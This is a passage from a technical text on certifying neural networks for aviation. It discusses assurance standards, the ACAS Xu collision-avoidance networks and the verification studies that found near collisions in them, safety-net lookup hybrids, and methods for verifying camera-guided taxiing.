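In Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard, the developer has to show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour, by addressing generalization, stability and robustness. The developer then has to show that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties. A proof about the trained network would count as evidence at the first stage, but would count at the next only if someone showed that it also held for the implementation.

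According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries instead that the draft standard emphasizes the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished product. It expects applicants to write requirements for characteristics of the trained model, such as sensitivity and expected error, and then to supply evidence that the deployed system meets them. A certificate suits this approach well because it describes a finished network rather than its development.

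Neither route covers the most critical functions yet. Aviation engineers give each item an assurance level from A, for the most severe consequences of failure, down through D, for minor ones. EASA will initially refuse applications with learned components at level A or B, and the first edition of the joint standard covers only C and D. Cofer's hope that simple networks could qualify up to level A therefore goes beyond what either route allows.

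### Credit by objective, and a decision about departure

As under DO-333, credit for an objective comes with a claim that a developer can use in an assurance argument. Here the claim is "The trained model is stable throughout the domain", and an assessor can see that the test windows are only part of that domain. Strong stability evidence cannot make up for poor data, because separate objectives cover the data.

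But a list of satisfied objectives does not explain why meeting them makes this use of the network safe. EASA wrote the same objectives for bearings and drones. A developer can meet the stability objective with a limit of 20 hours or 200, and only an argument about how maintenance staff use the estimate can show which limit is tight enough.

Nobody has had to settle that question for the bearing estimator. *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation* describes health monitoring as an additional activity alongside the maintenance programme and notes that regulators, operators and manufacturers do not yet recognize certified credit for it. If the estimate is too low, the airline replaces a good bearing, and if it is too high, the regular inspections should still find the damage. Because the aircraft's safety depends on those inspections, the estimator could be quite poor without endangering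 anyone.

A low assurance level also requires little evidence of this kind. Cofer suggests that developers test level D software as a black box against its requirements and provide some additional information about the domain, the data and the network's architecture. Collins took a similar approach with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed a method of compliance for it at level D after Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and test results. ForMuLA shows that engineers can apply proofs to a realistic component, but not that an authority would rely on them, because the component's use does not require the authority to do so.

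Now suppose that an airline lets the same kind of network decide whether an aircraft may depart. The next inspection is 200 flying hours away, and the made-up estimator returns 300. Let r be the bearing's true remaining life, x the window without sensor noise and x′ the noisy window that the network receives. If the noise adds at most 20 hours and the estimate for x is at most 60 hours too high, then:

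> f(x′) ≤ f(x) + 20 ≤ r + 60 + 20

With f(x′) = 300, the bearing has at least 300 − 20 − 60 = 220 hours left, and the aircraft may go. The stability certificate supplies the 20 hours. The larger term, 60 hours, must be a limit for every window that leads to a departure, but a test dataset usually yields an average or a percentile. Finding that limit requires recordings of bearings whose true life is known. If airlines replace most bearings before they fail, such recordings will be scarce for the hardest decisions.

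The 20 also needs more support. It has to hold around the window of sensor data from the aircraft at the gate, which is probably not in the test dataset, so the unproven step from local to global stability now matters. The estimate of 600 hours produced by the failed sensor would clear the aircraft with a wide margin, so the airline would also need a robustness proof or a separate monitor that rejects such windows. If the airline has lengthened its inspection intervals because it trusts the estimator, it has removed the safeguard that made the errors harmless. The safety assessment would then have to base the network's assurance level on what happens when the bearing fails in flight. If that level were A or B, EASA would not at first accept the application.

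## The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

A wrong estimate from the bearing network can affect an aircraft only through maintenance staff and their inspections. A collision avoidance system directs the aircraft's turns itself. It works in a closed loop, meaning that each turn changes what the system measures a second later. The ACAS Xu networks are among the most popular test cases for verifiers, and researchers have proved many properties of them, but the networks can still steer an aircraft into a near collision.

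### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each combination of sensor readings and stored it in a lookup table. The table needs over 2 gigabytes, which is a concern on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it using under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks as an early prototype.

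The system steers one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. It uses seven inputs:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the angle θ to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time τ until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The designers restricted τ to nine values and trained 45 networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

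### Ten properties and their proofs

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that searches for an input that violates a given property. Each ReLU unit has two states, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the network is linear within each one. Reluplex first ignores the ReLU rule and solves the linear part. It then repairs the units that break the rule, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

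The team checked ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Each pairs a region of inputs with a requirement on the scores. Two of them read as follows, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

> φ3: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

> φ5: if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then "strong right" has the lowest score.

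In φ3 the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In φ5 it is very close, slightly to the left, and also oncoming.

| Property | Requirement, in short | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proven on 41, undecided on 4 | 110 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proven on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
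| φ3 | Intruder ahead and oncoming: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proven | 8 |
| φ4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proven | 3 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, on the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proven | 5 |
| φ6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proven | 50 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
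| φ9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proven | 28 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proven | 6 |

The networks violated two properties, φ2 and φ8. The team accepted the behaviour that violated φ2 because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement had been too strict. The counterexample to φ8 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network.

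These functional properties define acceptable advice throughout a region that an engineer can describe in terms of flight. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness separately, on one network at five arbitrary points. At three of the points, they proved that changing the inputs by up to 0.1 never alters the advisory. At the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05.

Property φ6 alone took 50 hours to verify in the original run. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition tested φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, which, with one question for each of the other six properties, made 186 questions, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Verifiers are now expected to work much faster, since the original run for φ6 was about 1,550 times longer than this limit, but their proofs still cover only the same ten properties. The organisers chose the limit to keep the total within six hours, so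 it does not show that verifiers can settle every question in two minutes.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed loop safe. They count a near mid-air collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. The system starts to give advice when the intruder comes within 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. They made the task easier with several assumptions:

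- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps its speed, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.
- A collision counts only if it shows up at one of the checks, which come once a second.

A proof under these assumptions would cover only part of what a real system faces. The assumptions also make a counterexample more damaging, because sensor error or a slow response cannot explain it.

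The networks accept any real numbers as inputs, which makes infinitely many cases. Bak and Tran therefore added a rounding step before the network, so that every state in a small cell gets the same advisory. Their search then works as follows:

1. **List the near collisions.** Place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divide all possible near collisions into cells by position, speed and heading. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cases, counting the different last advisories and whether the vertical separation is changing.
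2. **Go back one second.** The last advisory fixes the ownship's turn rate, so an exact formula gives every state from which the aircraft could have arrived.
3. **Discard impossible pasts.** Round each earlier state and run the network on it, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Keep the state only if the network really outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. **Repeat from the states that remain.** If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a starting point that leads to a near collision.
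5. **Replay the encounter without rounding.** If the aircraft still come too close, the counterexample is real. If they do not, halve one of the cell sizes and search again.

In one encounter that Bak and Tran found by searching backward, the aircraft end up 254 feet apart. One second earlier, they are 1,299 feet apart and the advisory is "strong right". A second before that, they are 2,359 feet apart and the advisory is "weak right". At 61 steps back, they are 61,462 feet apart and the system has not yet given any advice.

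If the search finds no starting point, the proof holds only for the system with rounding, and the original system could still fail. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the aircraft's system by installing the rounding step in it, which would slightly reduce performance.

### Four near collisions

The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran publish four in detail:

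| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too late |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The ownship turns back into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The ownship keeps turning right during the last seconds |
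| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 | The advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the end |

The tail chase is the most worrying. The ownship had already cleared the intruder's path, and without the system there would have been no near collision.

In the slow-intruder encounter, the advice flips when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the angle θ goes from −179.3 degrees to 179.4 degrees. The actual change in angle is about 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the flip. A small box around the first input does not contain the second, so local robustness certificates could be valid at both points even though the advice flips between them.

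There are reasons to discount some of these cases. The fast-ownship encounter counts as a near collision by only 1.5 feet. In three of the four, the intruder flies faster than 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second), the maximum ground speed in the later ACAS X standards, but the slow intruder, at 231 knots, is well within that limit. Bak and Tran's random simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude also produced near collisions with intruders as slow as 550 knots.

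Near collisions were rare in those simulations, averaging about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing. Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by whether it reduces the total number of near collisions, and a system can do that while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. An assurance argument could perhaps accept this, but its top claim would have to be that the system reduces risk rather than that it guarantees separation.

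Bak and Tran did prove some conditions safe. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, their search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no route to a near collision in the rounded system. However, the proof checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could fall between two checks. They describe how to extend the method to continuous time, but their proof does not include this.

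It is also unclear whether the networks introduced the fault or copied it from the original lookup table. The title of their paper names the compression, but they did not run the table on these encounters. A table with the same range would also give no advice beyond 60,760 feet, so it could have the same late turn. The flip behind the ownship looks more like a problem with the networks, because a table can store the same advice at both ends of the angle's range.

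### Why the proofs did not add up to safety

Many of the ten properties held for the networks involved. In the tail chase, the advice came in turn from three networks, those for τ = 0 with a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", "weak right" and "strong right". Katz and colleagues had proved φ3 and φ4 for all three, and φ5 and φ6 for the one that starts the encounter. They had also proved φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks. The networks in the fast-ownship encounter included the one for which they had proved φ9.

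Those proofs do not conflict with the near collisions. Comparing the four published encounters with the property definitions shows that none ever enters a region covered by a property for the network in use. For example, φ3 applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the fastest ownship in the four encounters flies at 964. The region of φ3 covers about one 40-millionth of a network's input space. Even a network with only five inputs can be proven correct in many regions while errors remain possible in much of its input space.

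Properties φ3 and φ5 also apply too late to keep the aircraft apart. In φ3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet in that time. Property φ5 starts when the aircraft are 400 feet apart and the near collision has already happened. Both are still sensible checks that a network has learned the table's advice. Six of the other properties limit unnecessary or inconsistent turns.

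Each property also covers a single advisory, while the tail chase took more than 50. The first turn, at a distance of about 54,500 feet, was harmless by itself but became dangerous because the networks kept extending it. Each advisory helps select the network that gives the next one, so a proof about one network covers only the seconds when that network is in control.

Proofs about single advisories can add up to safety if they have the right form. An engineer would need a set S of flight states that meets three conditions:

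- Every permitted starting state is in S.
- No state in S is a near collision.
- From every state in S, following the network's advisory for one second leads to another state in S.

By induction, the aircraft then never leave S and never come too close. The third condition involves the aircraft's motion as well as the network. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers only properties that can be written as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the aircraft's position a second later is neither an input nor an output. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and proposed combining their method with existing work on safe regions for the lookup table to verify that the networks' advice avoids collisions.

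Verifiers can check such conditions if the physics is built into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, cersyve, that does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show, for every state in a bounded space, that the safe set contains no forbidden state and that the system never leaves the safe set. Finding a suitable S for a full collision avoidance system is a separate problem, and S cannot include the starting points of the four encounters unless the networks are changed first.

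### Falling back on the table

Another approach keeps the lookup table for cases that the network may get wrong. Damour and colleagues proposed such a hybrid in 2021, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network's advice is always consistent with the table. If the proof fails, the developers store the table's entries for that box in a small extra table, the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

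An incomplete verifier suits this design because an "unknown" result only takes up some memory. Damour and colleagues used a fast, approximate verifier first, then tried slower, exact ones on the boxes it left undecided. They limited the study to aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 percent of these boxes. The safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, and the networks themselves took up 122 and 218 megabytes.

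Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with an exhaustive check. They used two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. They ran each network on every grid point of its table and stored the points where it was wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
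| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks and safety nets together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By comparison, they estimate that a pure table would need at least 4 GiB of memory. Training used all the grid points, with none held back for testing. This is acceptable here because the network only has to memorise a known table, though it would be a serious mistake for an image classifier. A bad network also doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the safety net larger.

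The combined system matches the table at 100 percent of the grid points. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective LM-04, on generalization bounds, because no grid point is left to generalize to. This is their interpretation, not an EASA ruling. In flight, however, measurements almost always fall between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so their advice can differ from the system's. Damour and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their proofs covers a box, which is a continuous region.

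Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is safe. If the table's advice leads to a tail chase, a perfect Safety Net reproduces that advice. A study that followed the hybrid design sets out its certification argument in Goal Structuring Notation and links it to the objectives of the standard that became the draft ED-324. The study treats the table as the specification, so the table's safety needs separate evidence.

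### Why a handful of inputs is enough

An exhaustive check is possible because the networks have so few inputs. Five inputs with 40 values each make about 100 million combinations, which a computer can work through. Images have far too many inputs for this, as we saw from the number of boxes needed for MNIST. The ACAS X designers also kept each table smaller by using the previous advisory, and in the horizontal systems τ, to choose between networks.

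The full ACAS Xu specification is harder to check. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a network covering the real ranges of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points. A desktop processor took about 20 microseconds per point for HCAS, and at that rate the check would take less than seven hours per network. However, a more complex policy would probably need larger networks and a much larger safety net.

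Few inputs are not enough without a reference answer for every point. The table provides one here, but learned perception has no such reference.

### The score and the argument

The invented maturity scale gives its top level, Level 3, for a proof by a sound verifier. Applied to these networks, it would treat very different evidence alike:

| Evidence | Level for formal verification | What an argument still has to show |
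|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at five points | 3 | That the advice is right, and what happens everywhere else |
| The proven functional properties | 3 | That the sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart |
| Backward search with a fast ownship | 3 | That the result survives sensor errors, turning intruders and the time between checks |
| Safety Net on all grid points | 3, if the assessor accepts an exhaustive check as a proof | That the table is safe and rounding does no harm |

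A strict assessor might hesitate to accept the 2017 proofs because Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee soundness. But the assessor would have no reason to lower the score because of the near collisions, since they are consistent with every property proven in 2017.

In an assurance argument, the proven properties would support goals such as "The network never advises 'clear of conflict' in the situation of φ3". The top goal might be "An ownship that follows the advisories stays at least 500 feet from any intruder that flies straight." A reviewer could defeat that goal with the tail chase alone, without disputing any of the proofs.

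A better argument could combine the backward search with the Safety Net. A Safety Net already rounds its inputs, so developers could run the search on the same grid and test the exact system they intend to install. If the search found a near collision, they could correct the stored advice for the states leading to it and search again. The original table would then no longer be the specification at those points, and the developers would have to justify each change.

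## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing

Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers with known ranges, so an engineer can specify the inputs that a proof has to cover. A network that steers by camera receives images, and nobody can specify which images a runway will produce. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem on an experimental taxiing system. One group trained a second network to generate runway images and proved that the aircraft is safe for every image that network can generate. Another group replaced the camera and its network with a table of error rates and calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

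### From an image to a steering angle

Boeing's network, TaxiNet, takes an image of the taxiway and estimates two numbers. The cross-track error p is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ is the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller then chooses a steering angle φ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use this rule, with angles in degrees:

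> φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

(This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing 5 degrees away from it, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and that it ends up near the centre. Local robustness helps little here because it does not cover a skid mark, a change in light or the different view the camera has a second later.

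### Training a stand-in for the camera

Their method turns the camera into something that a verifier can handle:

1. Collect images. They placed a simulated Cessna at 10,000 positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format that the image network takes.
2. Train a generator to produce such images while a second network tries to tell them from the originals. The generator receives p, θ and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, called latent variables. These account for whatever the position and heading leave open, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
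3. Shrink the generator. Most verifiers need simple ReLU networks, so they trained one with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate the first generator.
4. Join the generator to the image network. The result is a single network with four inputs instead of 128.
5. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables.
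6. Calculate which cells the aircraft can reach next, and repeat.

The last step uses the aircraft's equations of motion, where v is its speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between its front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the time step:

> next p = p + v · Δt · sin θ
>
> next θ = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

In an invented example, a cell has p between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and θ between 0 and 0.5 degrees, and the verifier shows that φ lies between −3 and −1 degrees. After a one-second step, p is between 2.0 and 2.24 metres and θ is between −3.0 and −0.5 degrees. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as reachable.

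To test the first property, Katz and colleagues marked all cells beyond the runway's edge, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, much as Bak and Tran searched backwards from a collision. The aircraft can never leave the runway from an unmarked cell, and the unmarked cells include every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. For the second property, they followed the aircraft forwards from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centre and no longer changed.

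The proof failed near the runway's edge when the aircraft was pointing outwards. The aircraft probably has too little time to turn there, but a marked cell is inconclusive because the rectangles include states that the aircraft can't reach.

This guarantee is much closer to a system claim than the ten ACAS Xu properties. It covers the closed loop and holds for every sequence of images the generator can produce when the latent variables take any permitted value at each step. However, Katz and colleagues narrowed the permitted values after seeing their first verification results. The generator often produced flawed images near the limits of the latent variables, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36 percent of the possible pairs of values. They report that the generator still matched the training images about as well, but an assurance argument would need to record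 the change and the reason for it.

### Tighter bounds and larger networks

In the invented cell, the upper limit for θ combines the largest heading error with the weakest correction, but the controller corrects most strongly when the heading error is largest. Interval arithmetic lost precision in the same way for the press. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) preserve the link between state and steering, and analyse two control steps at once instead of rounding up to whole cells after each. The region where the aircraft finally settles shrinks from 661 cells under the original method to 240.

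They also applied their method to an emergency braking system that has to stop a car behind a stationary one. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For a convolutional controller that acts 20 times a second, simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the remaining cells safe, while analysing three steps at once proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided.

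Cai and colleagues then slowed the controller to 5 decisions a second. The number of unsafe cells in simulation rose by 4.4 percent, but the share of cells left undecided fell from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, because the analysis accumulated less error over fewer steps. A score based on the share of states proven safe would therefore have been higher for a slightly worse controller.

In taxiing too, a certificate for one control rate does not automatically apply to another. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that the original proof assumes one steering decision per second, with the aircraft travelling 5 metres between decisions. To analyse a controller that steers continuously, they replace the joined network with local linear formulas plus a margin for error.

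Verifiers are also becoming easier to use for such problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition introduced a new version of its specification language, which can describe several networks in one query.

### Learned changes to an image

Generators can also define the region for an image classifier, as Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) do in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They cite the taxiing study as earlier work and extend the approach to generators that end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function common in image generation. Their generator takes an image x and latent variables z, and returns x with, say, more fog. The verifier has to prove:

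> for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier gives the generated image the correct class

They tested 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image:

| Images and change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

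This addresses the problem that fog and rotation fall outside the usual pixel-distance regions. But δ limits the generator's latent variables, and the amount of real fog that corresponds to a δ of 0.1 depends on the generator and even on the image. An engineer would have to convert δ into something measurable, such as visibility in metres, before using the result in a hazard analysis.

### Replacing the camera with a table of error rates

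Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyse a full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They run it on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and count its mistakes, so they need neither a generator nor a proof about the network. To keep the table of counts small, they sort positions into five classes and headings into three. TaxiNet gets the position class right for 62 percent of the images and the heading class for 70 percent.

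| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These shares become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For example, an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should continue straight. The published probabilities for position and heading together imply that it does so 61 percent of the time, turns right 27 percent and turns left 12 percent. If it turns right and then misjudges its heading, it may turn right again, which in this coarse model breaks the heading limit of 35 degrees. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 1 percent chance of breaking the limit within the first two decisions.

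A program called a probabilistic model checker does the same calculation for longer runs, taking less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The error rates are only estimates. For instance, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but could not get beyond four steps in two hours of computing.

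They also found a use for checks on single images. A run-time guard tests each image before the controller acts on it, and the system takes another picture if the test fails. Local robustness could serve as the test, but they used rules learned from the network's past mistakes because standard tools did not suit TaxiNet. About 82 percent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76 percent instead of 70. The value of a local certificate could be measured the same way, by checking how much more accurate the network is on images that have one.

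The main weakness is that one table averages over all conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly for 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would deviate too far from the centreline over 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

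| Lighting over the 40 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for darkness. For unpredictable lighting, Watson and colleagues also give a rule that if the error probability is at most ε in every period, and certain conditions on the aircraft's state carry over from one period to the next, the probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. But somebody still has to identify the relevant environmental conditions beforehand, because splitting by light would not reveal a problem with wet tarmac.

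The Markov chain also draws a new error at every step, while real errors often persist. If a shadow makes TaxiNet misread the heading once, TaxiNet will probably misread it again a second later. The chain's estimate of the probability of leaving the taxiway could therefore be badly wrong even if its average error rate is right.

Each method has strengths the other lacks. The generator gives a worst-case guarantee, but Katz and colleagues obtained it for a small network that takes 128-pixel images. The table works for a network of any size and gives a number even when the system is unsafe. Both methods depend on whether the collected images represent those the aircraft will encounter.

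### Does the generator cover the real images?

The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so the guarantee does not extend to camera images it cannot produce. Generating images that no camera would record does not threaten the guarantee, but it makes the verifier prove more than necessary, and the verification may fail. A generator that returned one fixed image for each state would be the easiest to verify, but it would be the least useful because the proof would cover only that image.

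Katz and colleagues also trained and rejected a small generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centreline. In the braking study, Cai and colleagues limited each of the four latent variables to within 0.01 of zero. The variety of images this allows depends on the generator, so a reviewer should ask to see the images at both ends of the range.

To measure coverage, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image in the L2 norm, where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. For the generator they chose, the worst-matched training image was near the edge of the state space, and the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle in its closest generated image. The image network made similar errors on original and generated images, and the aircraft followed similar paths with both kinds of image from each of nine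 starting positions.

These are sensible checks, but a close match is not the same as coverage. If a real image is at distance 0.5 from the nearest generated one, the proof does not apply to it. A local robustness certificate could close this gap. Suppose the verifier bounds the steering angle for every image within r of any generated image. The proof then covers a real image o, taken in state s, whenever:

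> ‖o − G(s, z)‖ ≤ r for some permitted z

G(s, z) is the image the generator produces. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and noise to future work. This combination would be harder to verify because all 128 pixels would become inputs again.

An engineer would also have to test the condition on new images, since a generator fits the ones it learned from. If 10,000 new images all pass, up to 0.03 percent of images from the same source could still fail, at 95 percent confidence. A five-minute taxi with one image per second uses 300 images, so the chance of encountering at least one uncovered image could be as high as 9 percent. The worst-case proof therefore supports only a statistical claim, although one uncovered image may do no harm.

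Testing on these images, however extensive, would provide no evidence about images from other sources. The 10,000 training images come from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Someone would have to show separately that the simulated images resemble those from a real camera at a real airport. A list of tested conditions also cannot establish that nothing else will appear in front of the aircraft.

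Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits their guarantee. They suggest having people inspect the counterexamples, since a failed proof may reveal a fault in either the classifier or the generator. This helps only when a proof fails, and no counterexample will contain snow if the generator never produces it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes validation part of the method. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a guarantee and then checks it against a deployment setting.

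Developers should also keep the generator used for the proof separate from any used in training. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier trained with a learned model of the expected change was easier to certify against that kind of change. If the same generator is used for both, the classifier may learn the generator's peculiarities, and the proof cannot reveal this.

### How the generator's grade limits the claim

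A maturity scale can grade the generator in the same way as a simulation, by asking what somebody compared it with and how independently. An assurance argument uses the certificate, but needs a second goal beside it:

- Goal G1: The aircraft stays on the runway in the specified conditions.
- Goal G2, supporting G1: The aircraft stays on the runway for every sequence of images that the generator can produce.
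- Goal G3, supporting G1: The generator can produce every image that the camera will record in those conditions.

The proof establishes G2, and the evidence behind the generator's grade belongs under G3. G1 needs both, along with evidence for the equations of motion and the deployed software. On a score sheet, the proof might earn Level 3 and the generator Level 1, but an average of 2 would hide the proof's dependence on the generator. The tighter bounds of Cai and colleagues improve the evidence for G2 but not for G3.

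A low grade should therefore narrow the claim instead of just lowering a total. The following scale is invented:

| Evidence for the generator | Strongest claim that the proof can support |
|---|---|
| Its images look right | The aircraft stays on the runway for generated images |
| It comes close to its training images | The same claim, with some reason to expect similar behaviour in the simulator |
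| New simulator images fall within a proven noise margin | The aircraft stays on the simulated runway, except for a stated share of images |
| New images from the real camera do so too, across the operational design domain | The same for the real runway, in the tested conditions |

The study by Katz and colleagues is in the second row. Their guarantee is a useful engineering result, but it does not prove that a Cessna can taxi safely at a real airport. The grade also applies only to one particular generator. Retraining that generator to include rain would mean redoing both the proof and the validation.

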